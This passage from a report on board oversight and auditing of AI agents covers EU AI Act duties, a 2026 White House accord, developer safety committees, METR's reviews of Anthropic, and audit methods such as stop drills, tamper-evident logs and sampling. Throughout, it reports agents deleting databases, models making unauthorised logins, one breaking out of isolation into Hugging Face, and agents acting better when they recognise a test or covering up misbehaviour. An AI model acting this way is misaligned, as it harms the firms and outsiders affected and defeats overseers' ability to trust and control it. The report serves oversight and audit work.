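The high-risk duties would therefore not have applied to agents like those that deleted the databases at Replit and PocketOS, or to the procurement agent that bankrupted its foundry. The list is meant to protect people's safety and rights, and a company that loses its own data or supplier mostly harms itself. That is a reasonable aim for a public law, but it leaves boards to manage much of the risk from agents.

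A system's status can change with its use, as Erpenbach warned. If staff use a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, the company may become the legal "provider" of a high-risk system, with all the duties of a firm that developed one. A board can reduce this risk by requiring managers to list both the software each agent runs on and the decisions it influences. Nannini and colleagues similarly advise providers to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects.

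Companies have more time to do this than the Act first allowed. The duties for uses on the list were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 29 June that year the EU's member states gave final approval to a delay. Gardhouse and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses on the list, such as recruitment and credit, and the later one is for AI in regulated products. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts most high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. That exemption may not last long for an agent whose vendor replaces the underlying model every few months.

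### Records, human oversight and the duties of users

Article 12 is one of the three articles of the Act that matter most for a company's control of a high-risk agent. It requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. It specifies which events to record only for some biometric systems. To reconstruct what an agent did, a company would need a record of at least each request to use a tool, the result, any approval and the model version.

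Article 14 requires providers, the firms that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Awareness is unlikely to be enough, since even Anthropic's professional testers grew less vigilant as their sessions went on. IMDA's advice to audit the reviewers is better because an audit can reveal that decline.

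Article 26 covers deployers, which are organisations that use a system in their work. A deployer must:

1. follow the provider's instructions
2. assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
3. monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and report serious incidents
4. keep the logs under its control for at least six months
5. tell workers before using the system in their workplace, and tell people when it helps make certain decisions about them.

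Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act places the duties on the company and assigns none to its directors. In Delaware, though, directors who knowingly let a company break the Act could face an oversight claim.

The legal minimum of six months for keeping logs may also be too short. Anthropic took about seven months to discover an intrusion by one of its models, and a company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence by then.

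As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance that specifically addressed AI agents, according to Nannini and colleagues. European standards bodies are writing technical standards, which they aimed to complete by the end of 2026. Nannini and colleagues reason that a standard on cybersecurity would have to cover limits on an agent's privileges that are enforced outside the language model. If they are right, companies will find it hard to avoid some architectural constraints on high-risk agents, because following the official standards is the easiest way to show compliance. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. That would rule out some agents that learn from their own past work, unless the company records what changed.

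### Holding only the steps that depend on an approval

Article 14 lets the form of oversight vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI distinguished three forms: a person can take part in each decision, monitor the system and intervene when needed, or decide more generally whether and when to use it. A board can realistically do only the last. The company's employees have to do the other two, and taking part in each decision slows an agent down the most.

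The system can avoid some of that delay by holding only the steps that depend on a pending approval and letting the agent continue with the rest. Suppose the online retailer receives 200 applications for warehouse jobs. An agent ranks them and proposes ten people to interview, and a manager takes three hours to approve the list.

| Next step | Depends on the shortlist? | While the manager decides |
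|---|---|---|
| Invite the ten applicants to interviews | Yes | Held |
| Send rejections to the other 190 | Yes | Held |
| Draft questions about warehouse work | No | Goes ahead |
| Check that applications for a separate driving job are complete | No | Goes ahead |

If the first two steps take the agent an hour in total and the other two take two hours, the work finishes after six hours when everything is paused. With selective holding it finishes after four, because the agent does the independent work while it waits. Without any approval it would finish after three, but up to 190 people could receive rejections that no person had considered.

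It is hard to know which steps depend on which. If the agent bases its interview questions on the ten applicants' CVs, the questions depend on the shortlist. Two purchases can look independent but draw on the same budget. A system like CaMeL could help, because the labels it puts on untrusted data could also mark everything that derives from an unapproved decision. The system around the agent has to enforce the hold. An independent step can still be dangerous, so a payment or a deletion needs its own limit.

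### When a stop button is too late

Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems that operate largely without people. For example, the stop button in Article 14 has to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", which is easier for a machine on a factory floor than for an agent halfway through a task. It also would not have helped with PocketOS's agent, because no one could have pressed a button in time.

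Stopping an agent partway through a task can make matters worse. If someone stops the manufacturer's agent after it has cancelled the old supplier's contract but before it has signed a new one, the manufacturer has no supplier. The agent may also have passed tasks to other agents, which continue unless the button stops them too.

Rollbacks have a related weakness, because they restore only the company's own systems. If the retailer discovers on Sunday that an agent has corrupted its database, it can restore Friday's copy. But that copy has no record of the 500 refunds the agents paid on Saturday, so the agents might pay all 500 again. To prevent this, the retailer would have to compare its records with the bank's before letting the agents resume.

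These problems make it harder to stop an agent, but stopping one can still be useful. Companies can plan for them by having the agent sign the new contract before cancelling the old one, letting the stop button control every agent's access instead of just one program, and practising stopping an agent in the middle of a task.

### A certificate and a yearly declaration

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI. Senior managers adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls and review the results. An outside body can audit this process and certify that it works, but the certificate does not establish that any particular agent is safe. The auditor might confirm that the retailer assesses the risks of its refund agents every year without judging whether $200 is the right limit. The certificate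 also does not prove compliance with the AI Act, for which the European standards bodies are preparing a separate standard on quality management.

Directors themselves have more to do under the UK Corporate Governance Code. Provision 29, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, says that the board of a company with a main commercial listing in London should review its risk management and internal controls at least once a year. The board should declare in the annual report whether the material controls were effective at the balance sheet date, and describe any that were not and what it is doing about them. A company may depart from the provision if it explains why. Boards decide which controls are material, but a retailer that lets AI agents move large sums would have trouble justifying a decision to exclude the limits on those agents.

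The declaration resembles the yearly certificate that US brokers' chief executives sign, but it comes from the whole board and covers far more than trading. However, it can miss failures that were fixed earlier in the year. If a company adds a hard limit only after an accident in May, as Citigroup did, its board could truthfully declare in December that the limit was effective. Directors who want a fuller picture can ask managers for every failure of a material control during the year, including those since fixed.

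| Framework | Legal force | Who is answerable | Limits required | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | The organisation and the people who oversee its agents | None, but it recommends least privilege, containment and approval gates | None, but it recommends logs, tests and audits of reviewers |
| MAS guidelines | Not law, but the regulator expects compliance in stages from October 2027 | The institution, with oversight by its board and senior management | In proportion to the institution's risks | Policies and procedures first, then life cycle controls from October 2028 |
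| AI Act, for high-risk systems | Binding, with fines, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers | The ability to override and stop the system, but no fixed caps | Automatic logs, which deployers keep for at least six months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, unless a contract demands it | Senior management | Those the organisation selects after assessing its risks | Internal audits and management reviews, plus an outside audit for a certificate |
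| Provision 29 | Comply or explain | The board | None | A yearly declaration on material controls |

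## The White House Accord and board committees at AI developers

A voluntary agreement signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 gives directors a specific job, but only at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. By contrast, Singapore's framework lets a company leave oversight of its agents to department heads, and the EU's AI Act gives directors no duties of their own.

### The four layers

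President Donald Trump signed the agreement with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of five other companies: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump wants federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". It has two pages, one of them for signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, in which each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

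1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. It also makes sure that they do not hack or access other systems "in unintended ways".
2. **An internal check.** A team inside the company makes sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. **An outside assessment.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
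4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and outside auditors. It oversees their work and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The words about hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

Large companies already use a similar structure for their accounts. Finance staff keep the books, internal auditors check the work, an outside firm audits the result, and a committee of directors oversees all three. EY's *Explore the digital audit committee guide* notes that every US company listed on an exchange must have an independent audit committee or an equivalent. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton's *Audit Committee Guide* (2026), the committee's tasks include monitoring internal controls, the outside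 auditor's qualifications and independence, and the performance of the internal and outside auditors.

The accord copies this structure without any equivalent of the rules that support it in financial auditing. Financial auditors follow detailed standards, and a regulator inspects their work. The audit committee, not management, hires them, and investors can read their opinion.

### Following one finding to the board

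Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in three weeks. Staff run it on 2,000 practice tasks, and their monitoring software flags three in which the model found a stray password and used it to log in to another company's server. The staff who run the controls delete the password and report the problem as fixed.

The internal checking team finds that other stray passwords remain and that the monitoring software was not connected to 400 of the 2,000 runs. The outside evaluator then stages 50 forbidden logins to test the software, which catches 40.

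The committee can combine these results to estimate how often the model makes forbidden logins. The software covered 80% of the runs and catches about 80% of forbidden logins, so it would have detected only about 64% of them. Since it detected three, there were probably about five in all, or one in every 400 runs. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate. At this rate, if customers gave the model 100,000 similar tasks a day, it would make about 250 forbidden logins, and the software would miss about 50 of them.

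Directors who heard only from the staff running the controls would think the problem was solved, much as Boeing's directors relied on their chief executive's assurances after the first crash. The other two reports show that the fix was incomplete and the monitoring unreliable.

The committee cannot repair anything itself, but it can tell managers to remove every stray password and connect the software to every run, set a deadline, and have the evaluator repeat the test. If managers resist, it can take the matter to the full board, which can dismiss the chief executive. The committee can postpone the release only if the board has given it that power.

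The committee may also learn of a problem too late. Boeing's safety committee met about every six weeks. If a developer's committee met that often, the model could be on sale before the next meeting. A developer therefore needs a rule that certain findings, such as any unauthorised login to an outsider's system, go to the committee within a day or two.

### What the text leaves open

The accord commits companies to resolve problems promptly, but the published wording gives no deadline for doing so or for setting up the committee. It also does not mention any power to stop a release. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

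TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. A developer could therefore hire a lenient evaluator, restrict what it may examine and keep a bad result private. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from AI companies and more than 250 Fortune 500 executives. But the accord does not require evaluators to use this or any other framework.

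It is also unclear how separate the internal checking team must be from the people it checks. OpenAI merged its safety and research work under a new vice president in July 2026, as its head of safety was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Merging safety and research can help, because safety staff who work beside researchers may notice problems earlier. But a checking team that answers to the executive responsible for launching a model has a reason to judge that model leniently.

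The word "independent" is just as vague when applied to directors. Zuckerberg has long controlled a majority of the votes at Meta, so even a director with no other tie to him depends on him for re-election.

The promise may still have some legal effect. If a listed company told investors that an outside evaluator checked its controls when none did, those investors could sue it for misleading them. In Delaware, reports to the committee would also be evidence of what its members knew, which matters when shareholders accuse directors of ignoring a red flag.

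### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI already had a committee with more definite powers. Its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and is chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Under these commitments, the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter may attend meetings of the company's board but is not a member. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), confirms that the committee has the final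 say on new models, including the Astra model that OpenAI released in September 2026.

The committee can use this power well only if warnings reach it. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In the best-known case, a model bypassed the mechanism meant to isolate it from the web and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

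Staff may also become afraid to give warnings. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal has left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. One of the three had been the technical contact for the evaluation group METR during the Hugging Face investigation. This is only their side of a dispute, but the risk they describe applies to any developer. Outside evaluators rely on employees to explain the systems being examined, and if employees stay silent, the committee will receive a less complete report without knowing it.

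Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI models from human feedback, joined the committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He wants outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The accord makes this hard because it lets companies keep their evaluators' findings private.

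Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works less directly. It cannot halt a release itself, but it can appoint directors who might. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would in time appoint a majority of its directors. Under the original terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Because the trustees are not directors, the Trust is not the board committee the accord describes, and Anthropic would have to form one separately. OpenAI's committee fits the description better, although it sits on the foundation's board instead of the company's.

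A developer could combine OpenAI's design with Anthropic's. OpenAI's is the better protection against a single dangerous release, because someone outside the company's management can block it. Anthropic's could do more over several years, because directors choose the chief executive and set the company's priorities.

The accord does not require its signers to report progress, so outsiders cannot easily tell which of them have formed a committee since September. According to Deutscher, the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, so some had little to change. Anthropic published its report on unwanted actions by its agents ten days after the signing, and METR published a review of one of Anthropic's risk assessments later in October. The accord probably did not prompt either publication, because Anthropic had begun its internal review and its work with METR before the signing.

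### Whether developers should police themselves

Trump's case for self-policing rests largely on expertise. According to Duball, he told reporters that outsiders would find it hard to get into the models because "they're very complex", and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misused them. The argument has some merit, since developers employ many of the people who understand these models best and rules can quickly become outdated. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. Developers also have their own reasons to be careful, as OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord a positive step in many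 ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

But complexity is a reason to bring in outside experts, and the accord provides for them. Law enforcement is also a poor substitute for testing because it usually acts after the harm is done, and there may be no criminal to catch when a model breaks into a server during a test.

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the harm from unsafe decisions. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on a board committee, because directors owe their duties to the company. Suppose a release would earn $1 billion and expose the company to $100 million in claims, but could do $5 billion of harm to people who have no way to sue. A committee that considered only the company's interests would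 approve it. Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic must also weigh the public interest because both are public benefit corporations, but Meta and Nvidia are ordinary companies.

Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory for leading developers. It would also place evaluators inside those companies and let the government block risky training. The accord gives no one outside a company that power. Under the proposed law, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

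David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had welcomed the accord as a sign that the companies were "accepting responsibility". He dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase describes regulation that serves the companies it is meant to control, often because small rivals cannot afford to comply. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million would spend half. Amodei's plan covers only leading developers, which would spare most small companies, but Sacks has a point because it would still apply to a young company about to catch up with Anthropic.

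But the same objection applies to the accord he praised, because its six signers agreed to meet regularly and write safety standards themselves. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers had already complained in August, when the White House agreed on an earlier voluntary framework with the large companies and kept the rules private. A public law would at least let those developers see the rules and argue against them.

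Other large companies also want legislation. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues for settling such questions through democratic processes. According to Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint came out in June and proposed turning recent and pending state laws into federal ones. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes further than the accord, which Microsoft did not sign, by calling for compulsory government tests of the most advanced models before release. Sacks could accuse both companies of the same motive, since they could afford to comply, but that would not make the tests less useful.

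The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, distrusts Anthropic for a different reason. The statement it organised on 18 November calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promises to pause on its own, The Next Web reported. Anthropic has argued that if careful developers stop alone, less careful ones will take the lead. This may well be true, but it is also the best argument against relying on a voluntary accord, because each of the six companies has the same reason to abandon an expensive safeguard as soon as it thinks a rival has.

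### Companies that only use agents

A company that buys its agents from a developer doesn't need to monitor a model's knowledge of biology or chemical weapons. Its internal controls are the limits on what its agents can access, spend and change. The rest of the structure suits it. At the online retailer, payments staff would manage the $200 refund limit, and internal auditors would regularly test it by attempting a forbidden refund. An outside firm might repeat the test once a year, and directors would see all the results.

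The retailer probably doesn't need a new committee for this. EY says an audit committee's work includes the company's risk management systems and internal controls, and limits on agents are internal controls. But audit committees already have a lot to do. A separate committee makes more sense where agents run something mission critical, such as trading at a brokerage, because a serious failure there could end the business.

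Directors of such a company usually need to pay more attention to increases in an agent's authority than to model releases. If the retailer's managers wanted to raise the refund limit from $200 to $2,000, or let agents sign supply contracts, the committee could require recent test results before it agreed. Mistakes are also easier to correct, because the retailer can withdraw an agent's access in an afternoon, while a developer cannot easily recall a model that thousands of customers depend on.

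The retailer is less able to learn about the model itself. If its agents ran on the model with the stray passwords, the accord would not entitle it to know that the developer's software missed a fifth of forbidden logins. It could ask the developer for a contract that guarantees a summary of the outside evaluator's findings and prompt notice of serious incidents. A small customer may not get those terms. If it doesn't, it should set its own limits, assuming that the developer's controls will sometimes fail.

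## Auditing an AI agent: METR's review of Anthropic and the methods open to a company

In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims Anthropic did not intend. The three reviewers agreed with the claim but thought the evidence for it was weak (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The White House accord calls for developers to arrange outside assessments, and METR's review shows how much the value of such assessments depends on what the assessor can see.

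Anthropic published its report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. It rated the risk as low, up from very low in February, as The Next Web reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. Under these claims, the models probably lack a strong ability to act covertly, severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases.

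The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A rating that rests on limited capabilities can go out of date quickly, because the next model will be more capable. Similarly, if an auditor finds an ordinary company's agent safe because it can only draft refunds, that finding no longer holds once managers let the agent issue them.

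Anthropic's public report acknowledges that its monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. It omits the details, partly to keep them out of future models' training data, which is a sensible precaution. But Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version, and the withheld examples led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A company's directors could likewise get too favourable a picture if they receive only a summary of an audit.

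### What METR could see and publish

METR based the October review on the internal risk report alone and called the work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

Anthropic had given METR more information for some earlier reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff. In March, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

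In the March review, METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. Its confidence came partly from the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. However, the January intrusion that Anthropic discovered only in August involved an early version of the same model. The intrusion happened in a security test, not in public use, so METR's statement was still accurate. But a lack of known incidents is weak evidence if nobody has searched thoroughly for them.

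METR's access has since widened. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that on 15 October Anthropic announced it was giving six METR staff company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. According to the article's headline, Anthropic has no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis. In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examines the risk that AI will speed up AI research and is based on wider access than the October review had. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

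Outsiders still cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, social ties that would disqualify a financial auditor, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges is right about authority, because METR cannot make Anthropic fix anything. The ties did not stop METR from publishing blunt criticism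 in October, but readers cannot know whether a reviewer with weaker ties would have gone further.

Before a board relies on an audit of its company's agents, it should ask:

- Did the auditor choose which records to examine, or read only what managers had prepared?
- What did the auditor request and not receive?
- What can managers remove from the report, and will the directors see the full version?
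- Who hires the auditor, and who can end the work early? A committee of directors is a better choice than the executive who runs the agents.
- Do the auditors have financial or personal ties to the people whose work they are judging?
- If the agents were much riskier than managers believe, would the auditor's methods have shown it?

### Listing the agents and their permissions

Auditors of the most advanced models also lack settled methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that developers do not make standardised claims an auditor could verify. An ordinary company can ask its auditor easier questions, such as whether the payment system rejects a $201 refund that no manager has approved.

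The auditor first needs an inventory of the agents. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper from the AI lab of the bank Santander, recommends a register of each agent's identity, version, owner, purpose and underlying model. A separate table sets out what each agent may do with each tool and type of data.

The managers' list of agents may be incomplete, so the auditor should compare it with an independent search. Suppose the online retailer's managers list 80 agents. The auditor searches network traffic for connections to AI companies and finds 50 agents, of which 40 are on the list. This suggests that the list covers about 80% of the agents, so there are roughly 100 in total, including about 20 that are not on the list. The auditor has found only ten of those. The estimate assumes that unlisted agents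 are as easy to find as listed ones. An agent on an employee's home computer would probably be missing from both the list and the search, so an inventory cannot prove that there are no other agents.

The next step is to compare the access each agent has with the access it uses. If a refund agent has 14 permissions but has used only five in the past 90 days, the other nine are candidates for removal. However, the agent may need one of those nine only for the year-end accounts. The comparison also cannot show whether the five permissions in use are appropriate.

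The comparison also misses access that nobody meant to give, such as through the token PocketOS's agent found. The auditor should therefore search the files each agent can read for passwords and tokens, and check what each one allows.

### Forbidden actions and stop drills

An auditor can check limits by attempting forbidden actions in a test copy of the company's systems. For the $200 refund limit, the auditor could send the payment system a $201 request without approval, five $190 refund requests for the same customer, a request for store credit, and a request with no amount. Because the payment system follows fixed rules, one rejection is good evidence that it will reject an identical request later.

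Testing the agent itself takes more work. The auditor gives it tasks that tempt it to break a rule, and has to repeat each task many times because the agent may follow the rule once and break it the next time. Unlike a limit in the payment system, an agent may also behave better if it recognises a test. This was METR's main concern about Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

Neither test can show that the controls will withstand a method nobody tried, or that the live system has the same settings as the copy. Citigroup, for example, had a hard limit in New York but not in London, so a successful test of the New York limit would not have shown that London lacked one. The auditor can use software to compare the two systems' settings and then attempt one harmless forbidden action in the live system, such as a $201 refund to a card the company owns.

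In a stop drill, the auditor tells staff without warning to halt every agent, and measures the time until the last action. The retailer's agents perform about 28 actions a minute on average. If staff need 12 minutes, the agents perform another 333 actions, which would cost about $67,000 if every one were a wrongful $200 refund. A malfunctioning agent may act much faster than average, so the company still needs a cap on total refunds. The auditor should also look for actions after the supposed stop, because an agent may have started other agents that are still running.

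A drill that begins with an order to stop leaves out the time staff take to notice a problem. To include it, the auditor can plant a harmless fault without telling anyone and time the response from that moment. Even this cannot establish how people will behave in a real emergency. Knight Capital's technicians knew that something was wrong, but they left the faulty router connected while they looked for the cause.

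### Replays, logs and the agent's own account

Replaying a logged decision can help an auditor understand why an agent made it. The log must contain the agent's instructions, the messages it received, the results its tools returned and the version of the model. The auditor uses this record to rerun the decision several times in a test copy of the agent, then changes one detail and reruns it.

Suppose an agent refunded $180 for a parcel that arrived a day late, after the customer threatened to post a bad review. An auditor replays the case 20 times, and the agent pays the refund 19 times. When the auditor removes the threat, the agent pays six times out of 20. The threat clearly influenced the agent, although the company's refund policy does not mention threats.

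Managers could use such a result in the mock legal defence that Sharma recommends. Replaying old cases on an updated model would also provide figures for Erpenbach's functional continuity review. But replays show only how an agent tends to behave, not what happened inside the model in the original case. They may also become impossible if the developer withdraws the old version.

Asking the agent why it acted is easier, but as Lemkin found with Replit's agent, the answer is not independent evidence because it comes from the system under investigation. The answer can suggest where to look, but the auditor should confirm it with records the agent did not write, such as those of the payment system.

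Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that companies should treat everything an agent writes as untrusted and protect the systems that record its work as critical to security. He also notes that in recent incidents AI systems left a lot of evidence in their written reasoning, so auditors should still read it. A written plan to get round a limit is strong evidence against an agent, but failing to find one does little to show that the agent behaved well.

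The log should be tamper-evident, so that nobody can change it unnoticed. A common method is to store with each entry a hash of the previous one, the same kind of short code that AP2 uses to tie a payment mandate to a basket. If someone changes a $2,000 refund to $200 in the log, the hash of that entry no longer matches the one stored with the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so the company should send the latest one to an outside firm every hour. Changes could then go unnoticed only in entries made since the last hash was sent.

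Hashes can reveal that someone has altered a log, but not that an entry was false when written or that an action was never logged. To check for these problems, the auditor needs another party's records. If the log contains 1,240 refunds for a day and the bank paid 1,243, the log is missing at least three.

### What 2,995 clean actions prove

To estimate how often agents make mistakes in ordinary work, an auditor can check a random sample of their actions. Suppose one action in 1,000 is faulty. A randomly chosen action then has a 0.999 chance of being sound, and the chance that all of *n* such actions are sound is 0.999 to the power *n*. The auditor wants a sample large enough that this chance is no more than 5%:

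**0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2**

To be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 0.1%, the auditor must check a sample of at least 2,995 actions and find no fault in any of them. At two minutes per action, the check takes about 100 hours.

That is a manageable amount of work, but the retailer's agents perform 40,000 actions a day, so a rate of 0.1% would still mean 40 faults a day. The retailer might accept 40 misdirected $5 refunds, but not 40 leaked customer files. Showing that the rate is lower would take a much larger sample.

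| Fault rate to rule out | Faults a day at that rate | Clean actions needed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 40 | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 4 | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |
| 0.0025% | 1 | 119,828 | 4,000 hours |

Sampling is even less useful for rare disasters. If ten of the 14.6 million actions the agents take in a year are ruinous, a random sample of 2,995 has about a 0.2% chance of including even one. The company can't rely on a sample to reveal such actions, so it needs hard limits to block them.

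The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault. If they recognise only 80%, a clean sample of 2,995 supports a rate below 0.125%, which allows up to 50 faults a day. An agent also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. With a true fault rate of 0.03%, less than a third of the limit, the sample would still contain at least one fault about 59% of the time. If the auditor accepts one fault, the sample needs about 4,740 actions to support the same 0.1% limit.

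Software can search every record instead of a sample, but the auditor has to measure how much it misses. One test is whether it finds cases the company already knows about. Anthropic reports that its search of 481 million transcripts found all four known intrusions. This is modest evidence, because a search that misses half of all cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. It is also weaker because Anthropic knew about the four when it ran the search. An auditor can get stronger evidence by planting 50 varied cases unknown to the people who built the search. A search that misses even 10% of cases would find all 50 about 0.5% of the time.

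### Agents that pass separately and fail together

Agents can each pass their own checks and still produce an unacceptable outcome together. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues show this by simulating 200 software components that decide on loans. The applicants belong to two equally creditworthy groups, but one has short credit histories, so the components' estimates for its members are less certain. The simulation sets this uncertainty at 0.65 for that group and 0.30 for the other.

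Each component estimates an applicant's creditworthiness, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and approves the loan if the resulting score reaches a threshold. The penalty is the uncertainty multiplied by a caution factor. The check is whether each component treats applicants with the same final score alike, and every component always passes.

As the simulation runs, a shared signal about loan losses makes all the components more cautious. Suppose two applicants, one from each group, both have an estimate of 0.70 and the threshold is 0.35. With a caution factor of 0.3, their scores are 0.61 and 0.505, so both get a loan. With a factor of 1, the scores are 0.40 and 0.05, and only the applicant with the longer history gets one. Over 20 runs of the simulation, the average gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 percentage points, the limit the researchers had set, to 41, and no check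 failed.

They then added software that monitored the gap. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, the software reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and applied a correction proportional to the excess. This held the gap at 5.2 points. But the software could measure the gap directly and without delay, which a bank's monitoring could not do. The simulation also did not measure what the correction would cost the lender.

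The result is a weaker argument against checking agents one at a time than the paper's title suggests. An auditor could have found the gap in a single component by comparing approval rates between the groups, so the problem was largely a poor choice of check. But testing only one component would still not reveal that all 200 were changing together.

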